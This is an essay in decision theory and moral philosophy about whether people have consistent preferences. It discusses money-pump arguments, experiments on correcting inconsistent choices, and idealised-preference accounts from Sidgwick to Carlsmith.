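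Other ways of combining several rankings have problems similar to those of voting. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can guarantee an ordering of three or more options if it meets four modest conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings, follow them when they all agree, compare two options only by how each part ranks those two, and give no part the final say on everything. A mind could avoid the problem by adding up how strongly each part prefers one option to another, but it would then need a common scale for looks and money, which Hayden and Niv doubt people have.

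It is also unclear whose preference such a vote expresses. The student's concern for looks has a ranking, but the student herself would have to live with Y. We could say that her real preference belongs to one privileged part, such as the far-sighted one. Economists have built models of this kind for drug addicts, with one system that plans and another that responds automatically to cues. Infante and colleagues find this reasonable for an addict who keeps trying to quit, but much less so for everyday inconsistency. Sotala describes a different division from neuroscience, with evidence that wanting something and liking it involve separate brain processes and that researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. He conjectures that what we like is closer to what we value than what we want is.

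If we say instead that the preference belongs to the whole person, it will depend on how we count her parts. Suppose the student cares about faces and figures separately, and both criteria rank the candidates as looks did. With four votes, X and Y now tie at two each, Y still beats Z, and Z beats X by three to one. The cycle is gone, although the student may care about looks as much as before.

### Learning and lying about what we value

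People talk as if they had consistent preferences, which is odd if they have none. They say they have found out what they really want, and sometimes they lie about it. Armstrong, who argues that preferences are not facts about the world, has raised this as a puzzle for his own view. A person who professes values she doesn't hold may hesitate or grimace, just like someone lying about where she was last night. But it seems she can lie about her values only if there is a fact about what they are.

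Armstrong answers that each of us has a model of our own values, which we also use to understand other people. A lie about values contradicts the liar's model of herself, so it can give her away just as a lie about facts can. But signs of lying can then reveal only what people believe about their values. A man who sincerely thinks he loves animals, and overlooks everything he does to the contrary, would show no signs of lying.

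John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a similar account. He thinks people learn what they value by treating their feelings as evidence that can sometimes mislead them. Someone who feels disgust at a plate of ant larvae may attribute it to an automatic aversion to insects and conclude that she has no real objection to eating them. Someone who normally loves singing but finds it pointless during an illness will probably blame the illness.

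Wentworth accepts that there may be nothing behind the readings. He compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. If half the screen turns blue, viewers will say that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed colour. They can also make good predictions about what they will see next, even though there is no apple outside the screen. If the apple were real, we could check it directly. The singer has no similar way to check whether her illness hid what she values or whether she values singing only when she is well. A critic of Wentworth's view objected that someone who tries ant larvae and enjoys them has learned something about ant larvae, and that a teenager who abandons an ideal has changed her values, not discovered them.

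The participants in the choice-blindness experiments may have been doing what Wentworth describes, but from false evidence. They believed they had picked a certain face, inferred that they must have liked it, and looked for features that would explain why. Francene's evidence is better because nobody has misled her about what she chose. If she asks herself which city she really likes best, she may learn that she can't stand the heat, or that her poor opinion of San Francisco comes from one bad hotel. Either discovery could be correct even if she has no underlying ranking of the three cities.

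## Whether people have reason to become consistent, and what they do when shown a conflict

Francene may have a reason to adopt a ranking of the three cities even if she looks for one and finds none. The best-known argument that she does is the money pump. Suppose she holds a ticket to Los Angeles, and each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay a dollar to act on it. A trader offers her a ticket to San Francisco in exchange for her Los Angeles ticket and a dollar, then New York for San Francisco and a dollar, and finally Los Angeles for New York and a dollar. She accepts each offer and ends up with the ticket she began with and three dollars less.

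To get from this story to the conclusion that she should become consistent, we need three claims:

1. Someone whose preferences form a cycle would make trades like these.
2. Only preferences that fit a utility function protect a person from such losses.
3. By her own standards, the loss gives her a reason to change her preferences.

### Whether Francene would make the trades

The trader succeeds only if Francene considers each offer without looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave for good as soon as she refuses one, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last offer if she reached it, so swapping San Francisco for New York would leave her with Los Angeles and three dollars less than she started with. She would rather have San Francisco, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts only the first, paying one dollar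 to fly to San Francisco, which she prefers to Los Angeles even at that price.

Planning ahead does not protect her from every trader. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed pumps that work on people who reason backwards. In a version for Francene, she holds a ticket to New York and gets three offers, which end once she accepts one. If she refuses all three, she keeps her ticket for nothing. The trader first offers to make her New York ticket final for a dollar. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for San Francisco, and if she refuses that, for Los Angeles. She would accept Los Angeles at the end, so refusing San Francisco would get her Los Angeles. She prefers San Francisco to Los Angeles, so she would accept San Francisco. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her San Francisco, and she would rather pay a dollar for New York, so she pays for a ticket she already has.

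She could avoid even this loss by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. But she would then have to turn down Los Angeles at the end, although she prefers it to New York and it would cost her nothing.

The argument also assumes that her preferences stay the same while she trades. Ines, who switches among three consistent rankings, could pay for the same three swaps if the offers came at the right moments. She would lose three dollars even though her preferences were never cyclic, so taking money from someone through such trades does not show that their preferences at any one time are inconsistent.

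### Whether only a utility function protects her

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who writes about rationality, defends the second claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He starts with a money pump involving pizza toppings, in which someone pays a penny and ends up with the slice he had at first. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, here keeping the slice and the penny, does strictly better.

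He then extends the idea from cycles to rates of exchange. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. If she had traded at one consistent rate, she could not have had this loss.

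The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $600,000 to save one life and passes up a chance to save another for $100,000, he could save more lives by moving the money. Leaving aside purchases too large for his budget, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never name one. Yudkowsky concludes that we can describe anyone who doesn't waste what she wants as having a utility function, and he cites a large family of "coherence theorems" in support. He grants that these theorems don't determine what anyone should want, since any of the six ways to rank three pizza toppings would avoid wasting the penny.

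The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that there are no such theorems. He examined the results that writers on AI safety usually cite and found that none of them states that people who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states which preferences a utility function can represent, and does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments also connect preferences with dominated strategies, but they aren't theorems, because they rest on premises that someone could reasonably reject.

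Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose Mira can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg makes no difference. She has a gap in her preferences, because if she were indifferent, the dollar would make her prefer the egg. She owns the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers her the album for both. She has no preference against the swap, so she might accept. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she might accept that too. She would then have the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what she started with.

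But Mira's preferences don't require her to make both trades. Thornley proposes that she never choose something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone. He shows that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy protects her from every money pump that exploits the gaps in her preferences and never requires her to act against a preference.

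The policy makes her choices depend on the past. Someone with identical tastes who had found the album in an attic could swap it for the egg, but Mira could not. This may look odd, but she loses nothing by it, and she can explain that she doesn't want to waste a dollar.

Francene could adopt the same policy, but only by acting against one of her preferences. After her first trade, she has turned down Los Angeles. The policy would then forbid New York, because she likes it less than Los Angeles, so she would stop at San Francisco even though she prefers New York to San Francisco. Thornley's reply therefore works much better for people with gaps in their preferences than for people with cycles. It also weakens the wider case for utility functions, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other conditions assume completeness.

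### Whether the loss is a reason to change

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, questioned the third claim. Francene preferred each ticket she bought to the one she gave up, even at the price she paid, though it seems to us that she spent three dollars on nothing. Grace asks why Francene should reform her preferences because of the lost money and ignore the improvements she got for it.

Grace's own example is a creature that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will pay $2 for an apple and then sell the apple for $1, and by its own standards neither trade is a loss. By repeating these trades, it could give away all its money. Grace infers that the creature is implicitly indifferent between keeping its money and losing it, and, once we include other goods, between almost everything. It could call becoming more consistent an improvement, but it could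 equally say the same of becoming less consistent. She compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

The inference chains the creature's attitudes, which assumes they are transitive, and an inconsistent creature's attitudes need not be. Grace herself notes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything. If we ask Francene to compare the Los Angeles ticket with the same ticket and three dollars less, she will prefer to have the three dollars, so she regards the result as worse than where she began.

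That comparison is also easier than the other three, because each city has some appeal, while having the same ticket and less money has none. Francene can reasonably treat the loss as a sign that something went wrong without concluding that her preferences are at fault. She could decide never to pay for a ticket she has already given up, which would cap her losses at two dollars in the original pump and leave all three preferences as they are. If she books one holiday a year and nobody is trying to exploit her, even that precaution may be unnecessary. She has a more practical reason to want a ranking when all three flights are on sale, since for each city there is another she prefers.

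### Arguing with people about their choices

Whether people accept consistency as a standard is partly an empirical question, and Leonard Savage was among the first to be tested. In 1952 Maurice Allais asked him to choose between gambles, and Savage's answers broke the sure-thing principle, which was part of his own theory. Under this principle, if two options lead to the same outcome in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. Savage reconsidered, changed an answer, and said that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

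In 1974, Slovic and Tversky presented both positions to 29 ordinary people, who chose between gambles like Allais's, read an argument against their choices, and then chose again. The most common response was still to violate the principle. The sample was too small to settle much, and no money was at stake.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 students, who could win real money. At first, 60 of them broke the sure-thing principle and 87 followed it. Of the 60, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument, but 33 of the 87 abandoned it after reading Allais's. The share of students who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after. The violations also became more systematic. At first they were divided fairly evenly between two opposite patterns, but afterwards 50 students showed the pattern Allais defended and only 11 showed the other.

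Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did, so these students were not simply doing as they were told. But both arguments were persuasive, and if everyone had read only Savage's, the experiment would have seemed to show that people become consistent once someone explains the issue to them.

### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow rather than lecturing them. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules, including transitivity. The researchers showed gambles as coloured circles, without the amounts, and explained that any rule a participant accepted would choose for her. If she accepted transitivity and then picked A over B and B over C, she would get A rather than C. If she declined the rule, she would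 choose between A and C herself.

To check whether the students would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who picks A over B and B over C. On average, about 85% of students wanted each standard rule, and 11% wanted its opposite.

The students then chose between gambles the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Accepting a rule did not make students more likely to follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once.

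Finally, each student saw her conflicts one at a time, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could determine her payment. In the table, "independence" is the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that replacing a prize with a better one improves a gamble, a condition that Allais's pattern breaks.

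| Rule | Students who wanted it | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposites | 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, students both gave up the rule and changed their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule. When students settled a conflict with a standard rule by doing only one of these, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite of transitivity. So a general willingness to follow rules explains some of the revisions but not all.

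The students who left conflicts in place may have been tired. In a version that charged students a dollar to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. A further online experiment with 500 people tested only independence and found less support for the rules. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite equally often.

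### Whether the results hold up

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the Ohio data one rule at a time. It confirmed that students preferred every standard rule to its opposite, but they were reliably more likely to revise their choices in favour of the standard rule for only two of the six. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from a set of three should still pick A when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues think the rules about mixing gambles may be too complicated for people to see what they did wrong. They add that in two of the three transitivity tests one gamble was clearly better than the others, so the violations were probably slips of attention, which are easy to recognise and correct.

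They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, using only the rule about sets of three. This time 78% wanted the rule, but 51% wanted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Many of them presumably did not understand the rules or did not mind which one determined their choices. On average, people who broke the standard rule corrected 21% of their violations, and people who broke the opposite rule corrected 7%. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than in Ohio, where the averages for this rule were 71% and 17%.

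Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used a different design and got different results. They suspected that the standard rules had looked good because they were compared with absurd opposites, so they left the opposites out. They called the rules "choice assistants" and showed students all their choices related to a rule together, including the consistent ones. They also displayed the gambles in a way that showed why someone might want to break a rule. In one pair, both gambles offered a 20% chance of €30, but one also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the other only a 38% chance. A single random number decided what both would pay, and for a fifth of the numbers the better gamble paid nothing and the worse one paid €30. Someone who hates to see what she has missed might therefore choose the worse gamble.

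Among 237 students in Bonn, 68% wanted transitivity and 28% broke it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the student ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the student ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the clear cases across four rules were intentional, including 73% of those for transitivity.

"Intentional" may be too strong a word for many of these cases. A student who declined a rule at the start because she liked choosing for herself, and then changed nothing at the end, would count as breaking it intentionally. Only 29% of the intentional cases involved any change of mind about the rule. Counting only students who had wanted transitivity from the start lowers the intentional share from 73% to 43%. The Ohio study has the opposite bias, because it let people revise only if they had already accepted the rule.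 Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many people would defend their violations if asked.

### Asking people to rank what they chose in a circle

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The students faced the same choice in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same overall chances. If their answers differed, they saw both together and said whether it made sense to choose differently. If their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options involved or tick a box to decline.

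Of these students, 237 returned a few weeks later and repeated the procedure. At first, they gave conflicting answers to 22.4% of the pairs of questions that should have had the same answer. By the end of the second session, this had fallen to 8.4%. Cycles fell even more, from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. The students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs that the researchers showed them, but only 1.9% of the consistent pairs shown as a check, so they were not changing their answers at random.

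One principle the students did not come to accept is that a choice should be the same whether or not the chooser knows what might have happened earlier but didn't. They kept choosing differently when the screen showed these missed possibilities in grey, even after several chances to revise. This suggests they were willing to keep an inconsistency when they thought it made sense.

The fall in cycles is harder to interpret, because anyone who numbers three options 1, 2 and 3 produces a transitive ranking, whatever she thinks of them. The instructions also told students who found two options equally good to put them in either order. The result shows that most students were willing to rank the options when they could have declined, but not that each ranking matched a preference they already had.

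### Endorsing a rule and having a hidden preference

The experiments support the claim that most people like transitivity as a general rule, and that many will correct a violation when someone points it out. But someone can accept that her preferences ought to be transitive without having any view about which of them should change, so correcting a violation does not show that she had a consistent ranking all along and merely failed to follow it.

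Suppose, for example, that Francene accepts the transitivity rule from the Ohio experiment. She makes two of her three comparisons herself, and the rule determines the third.

| Comparisons she makes | Choice the rule makes | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles | New York over Los Angeles | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles, Los Angeles over New York | San Francisco over New York | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
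| Los Angeles over New York, New York over San Francisco | Los Angeles over San Francisco | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Each city comes first in one of the rankings. Francene could sincerely endorse the rule and be content with the result each time, but her favourite would depend on which questions came first. In the actual experiments, people could decide which choice to change, so order may have affected them less than it would affect Francene. But the main results count the remaining conflicts, and two procedures could remove every conflict and still leave the same person with different rankings.

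Agreement between different people would not settle the matter either, because two people with different tastes for risk should end up with different rankings even if both procedures work perfectly. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in how cautious their students were on average, so the revisions do not seem to have pushed everyone towards the same answer. But the average could also have stayed the same if many individuals moved in opposite directions.

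Some revisions probably uncover an existing preference. A student who misread a gamble and chose an option that was worse in every respect wanted more money all along, and she will say so as soon as she notices the mistake. Other revisions look more like decisions. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants said that the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to fit the rule. This person may have had no settled preference in those cases and used the rule to form one. In the same experiment, people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to drop the rule, whereas people who did better were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that the people who changed their choices had thought hardest.

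Benjamin and colleagues offered the students at Cornell several possible answers to explain why they had revised a choice. One was that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and another was that answering all the questions "made me change what I want". The researchers counted both as endorsing the principle, which is reasonable, but only the first implies that the earlier choice failed to match an existing preference. A student who gave the first answer could still be wrong, since the choice-blindness experiments showed that people readily give sincere but false accounts of their own choices.

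Other ways of detecting mistakes have not provided an independent check. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people. One looked for misunderstandings of the options, another for low confidence, and the third for the same pattern of choices in similar tasks without risk, where it would clearly be an error. The researchers applied all three to a relative of Allais's pattern, in which people prefer the safer of two gambles but switch to the riskier one when the chances of winning both shrink in proportion. Looking for misunderstandings gave no reason to call this pattern a mistake, comparing it with riskless tasks suggested that it was one, and low confidence was more common among people who did not show it. Low confidence was also a poor sign that people thought they had chosen badly, because those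 who reported it often meant only that they might be unlucky or that the options were about equally good.

A better test for a hidden ranking would be to have the same person resolve her conflicts in several orders, with enough time between rounds for her to forget her answers. If Francene put New York first every time, we would have good reason to think she had favoured it all along. If her favourite changed with the order, she would have shown only that she can produce a ranking when asked.

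## Defining preferences by what an ideal version of the person would want

Francene's favourite city might change with the order of the questions because she answers them under poor conditions. She may be tired, or relying on a hazy memory of one hotel. Perhaps we should ask which city she would put first if she remembered everything about all three and had as long as she liked to think. Many philosophers, including Arneson, have used questions like this to define what a person really wants. In its general form, the proposal is:

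A person truly prefers A to B if, only if, and because she would prefer A to B after a specified idealisation.

An idealisation is a hypothetical change to a person, such as giving her full information or more time to think. On this proposal, she has a preference because she would have it after such a change. A doctor who asks what a patient would choose if she understood the risks might instead be treating the answer as evidence of what the patient already wants.

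Most of these philosophers were defining what is good for a person, and the definition suits that purpose better than it suits defining preferences. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes someone who would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now. Eating pineapple would plausibly be good for him, but it is stranger to say that he already prefers it to the apple he is about to eat.

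### From Sidgwick to Railton

John Stuart Mill supplied the basic idea when he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, stated it more exactly in *The Methods of Ethics*. If we explain "good" in terms of desire, he wrote, we should count as good what someone would desire if she thought she could get it by her own actions and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The stronger this desire would be, the better the thing is. The emotional requirement is demanding, since someone who knows the statistics on loneliness but can't imagine being lonely doesn't meet it.

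In 1979 the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for testing desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this process. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin 1991) gives the example of a wish for children that would fade if the person kept picturing the nappies, the squabbles and the sleepless nights. Brandt required only the information available to the person, which is much less than everything there is to know.

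The economist John Harsanyi applied the idea directly to preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi distinguished the preferences that a person's behaviour manifests, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, from her true preferences. These are the preferences she would have if she met three conditions:

- She had all the relevant factual information.
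- She always reasoned with the greatest possible care.
- She was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

Harsanyi did not think morality requires us to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants, but he also insisted that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for her. He reconciled these views by appealing to her true preferences. His third condition for true preferences, that the person be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, relies on a normative assumption, because we can't identify that state of mind without a view about which choices are rational. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi later added that a preference must be genuine, which excludes a compulsion to keep washing one's hands and tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated.

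Under all these definitions, the idealised person may be too different from the original. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little education whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self wants to work on a hard mathematical problem, but we learn little from that desire about what would make the labourer's life go well.

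Peter Railton's solution, published in 1986, was to treat the ideal self as an adviser. We ask what she would want her actual self to want, rather than what she wants for herself, when she considers her actual self's situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. An ideal self with a trained palate may want expensive wine but not want her actual self to want it, because her actual self would hardly notice the difference. This also helps with Thoma's example of the person who has no wish to read because she knows everything in print, since she could still want her less informed self to want a book. Railton holds that a person's interests, in this sense, consist in natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions. Zhuang was still disputing this analysis in 2025, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

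Shemmer points out that Railton does not explain how the adviser should get from her own desires to her advice. People often want others to want things for bad reasons. John, for example, wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often because that would be good for John. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote what is good for them, which is what Railton set out to define. If we are defining preferences, it would be just as circular to tell the adviser to respect what the person really prefers.

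Shemmer also considers an ideal self who converts to a religion, where the facts permit the conversion but do not require it. The ideal self now wants the actual self to convert too, although the actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer suggests that the ideal self should recommend only what the actual self could, in principle, reasonably accept. He thinks this is the only coherent and determinate reading of Railton's view, but that it conflicts with our ordinary intuitions about well-being.

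### Correcting a mistake and settling a conflict

Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol from a bottle he believes contains gin. If he knew what was in the bottle, he would put it down. In a case like this, it is easy to say what the man would prefer if he were better informed, because he already prefers gin to petrol and lacks only a fact about the bottle.

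Hubin argues that we don't need idealisation to explain such mistakes. Suppose a friend wants to make as much money as she can, and therefore wants shares in Megamotors, which is about to crash. She would stop wanting the shares if she knew the facts. But the reason she shouldn't buy them is that she wants money and the shares are a bad way to get it. When no further want is at stake, it is much less clear that the test matters. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite out of squeamishness if he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from. Someone happy with her partner might become insecure and no longer want to stay if she knew every thought he had ever had. Hubin sees no reason why either person should change plans now. Picturing the facts might even remove a desire through an accidental effect on brain chemistry. He concludes that Brandt should have asked whether a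 desire ought to survive the facts, not whether it would.

Idealisation is harder to apply when a person's wants conflict. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who knows that his habit is costing him his health, his work and control over his life, but who also enjoys the drug and dreads withdrawal. He isn't mistaken about what he is taking. Harsanyi says the addict's informed preference is whatever he concludes after careful reflection, even if he lacks the willpower to act on it. A dying patient might reasonably reach a different conclusion about painkillers. Freud refused strong ones during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. Harsanyi's answer respects the person's own judgement, but it does not explain how that judgement follows from what the person wanted beforehand. The addict may be finding out which want was stronger or deciding which one to side with.

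The philosopher Joe Carlsmith invented Francene as one of eight examples of people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Only Alfred is simply wrong about how to get something he wants. He wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without feelings. The others have subtler problems. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Giovanni thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, even though he sees no morally relevant difference between the two. Carlsmith supposes that if Francene thought about the money she could lose through her cyclic preferences, she would settle on ranking New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third.

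That could happen, but the risk of losing money doesn't determine which of her three preferences she should drop, and dropping each one would leave her with a different favourite. To get Carlsmith's ranking, we have to assume something more about Francene or about how she reflects. Dorsey complains that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook how different its roles can be. A method that works well in the case of petrol and gin may not help with three cities that Francene already knows perfectly well.

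### Whether one mind could take in all the facts

A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is unworkable, using a first kiss as one example. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, her ideal self needs to know what each would be like. But once she has experienced one, she can no longer experience the others as someone who has never kissed anyone. The order of her experiences therefore affects what she learns, and no order gives her an accurate impression of every option.

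Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains by contrasting choices between ways of life with choices between ice creams. We can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because eating one does not turn us into a different person. But a person needs one sort of character to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a different one to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

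We could try to avoid these problems by having the ideal self forget each life before she starts the next, and remember them all at the end. But she would then look back on them as a particular sort of person. A sympathetic person would probably find the obtuse life bleak, while an obtuse person might find the sympathetic one exhausting. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that we could avoid the difficulty by requiring the ideal self to know only what the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This is sensible, and Brandt had already weakened the requirement in a similar way. But it makes what someone truly prefers depend partly on the limits of her imagination.

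Rosati also doubted that we have to care what such an adviser wants. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults, and lacks the empathy to see how much it hurts them. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the situation fully, and so may want her to be kinder. But she may not care about this, just as someone who hates chocolate may not care what an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would want. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the woman wants to be a good friend, her adviser's wish reflects something she already cares about. But if she has no such ideal, it would be odd to say that she really prefers to be kind.

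Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, and Don Loeb objected that even a complete set of facts can be presented in many ways. Statistics about a famine and a film about one hungry child may both be accurate but leave the same viewer wanting different things. In the disease problem, the programme most students chose depended on whether the same figures were described as lives saved or as deaths. An ideal self would know both descriptions, but she would still have to think about the programmes in some particular way when she chose, and Brandt's instruction to be as vivid as possible does not specify which way.

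One response is to present the facts in every way and order, and count only the preferences that never change. That would work for choosing between petrol and gin, or between a holiday and a toothache. But it would leave out many of the preferences we hoped idealisation would settle, since people's answers depend on wording mainly when the options are close. Francene's preferences might easily be among those left out. Los Angeles could seem relaxed to her if she thought about it right after New York, but dull right after San Francisco.

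### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why philosophers who base value on desires should prefer idealised desires to actual ones. He compared desires to a watch. A watch needs a working battery to show the right time because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, if what is good for someone does not depend on her desires, it makes sense to improve the conditions under which she forms them. But these philosophers think that her desires determine what is good for her, so they cannot justify idealising in this way. Enoch suspected that they idealise only because actual desires give embarrassing answers, which is a poor reason unless something else makes those answers wrong.

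Enoch also considered a defence based on ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether we want something, we often try to imagine it more fully, and we then trust our reactions more. He replied that we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to get closer to. He accepted that his objection does not work against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that several of the best-known idealisers were doing this.

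Sobel's main reply is that an idealisation tracks what the options would really be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. These steps are meant to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and we can design them without knowing or caring which will win. Similarly, someone may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that the two of them would be miserable together. In Sobel's view, she in a sense wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would actually have.

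Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does give a good reason for correcting a person's picture of her options. But the ice-cream test works so well because the taster presumably wants the flavour she will enjoy most, so the test only has to find it. Sobel acknowledges this reading and replies that Enoch can't rely on it, because Enoch would also demand a justification for favouring basic wants over other wants. That may be a fair answer to Enoch, but someone whose basic wants conflict is in the same position as SuperReasoner, who knew exactly what the cake and the fruit would do for him and still couldn't rank them.

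Brandt gave a more practical reason for idealising. People dislike discovering that their desires depend on ignorance, and such desires tend to make them less happy. He admitted that this argument would not work on someone who did not care about happiness or about avoiding that discomfort, so it depends on what the person already wants.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith had long found it plausible that what people should value depends on what their idealised selves would value. His argument against relying on this view starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose program has a slot for its utility function, where the programmers have written "maximise paperclips". We could make Clippy far more intelligent and better informed, then read the slot to check that its values had stayed the same. But we would not need to idealise Clippy to learn its values, because we could have read the slot at the start.

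Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, although he accepts that others may dispute this. Our beliefs, wants and habits of thought are a tangled mess, and the idealisation is meant to turn them into something that can serve the same purpose as Clippy's utility function. So we can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because her values are whatever comes out at the end. We also can't choose the procedure that is best at finding the right answer, since the procedure is supposed to be what makes an answer right. Yet some procedures are clearly unacceptable, since enough rewiring could make anyone want only to eat bricks.

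The usual idealisations may change a person drastically. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which tiny mirror-like machines bounce complex patterns of light between them, computing something for which Carlsmith has no concept. Galaxy Joe can't explain why this is so good. He says it is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and says that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

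Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with the brick-eater if he were rewired the same way, so he can't tell from this prediction alone whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

More ordinary changes raise the same question. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, as it does most of its readers, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She considers this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would think it had opened her eyes. Or suppose that people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss usually come to regard bliss as the highest good. They may have learned how good it is, or they may have become addicted. To know what the altruist truly prefers, we have to decide whether her ideal self reads the novel and enters the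 machine.

### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick a procedure. We could rely on no one's attitudes, on the person's actual attitudes, or on her idealised attitudes.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, because once someone knows everything, what she wants depends only on her. Carlsmith finds this appealing but has several doubts. Some people would rather deceive themselves than know the truth, and it is unclear why their ideal selves should have to know it. The order in which someone learns things may also affect what she ends up wanting, and even ten books can be read in more than three and a half million orders. Chance can affect a person's life in a similar way. Someone who happens to fall in love with an enthusiast for Stoic philosophy may move to another state, read Seneca and make new friends.

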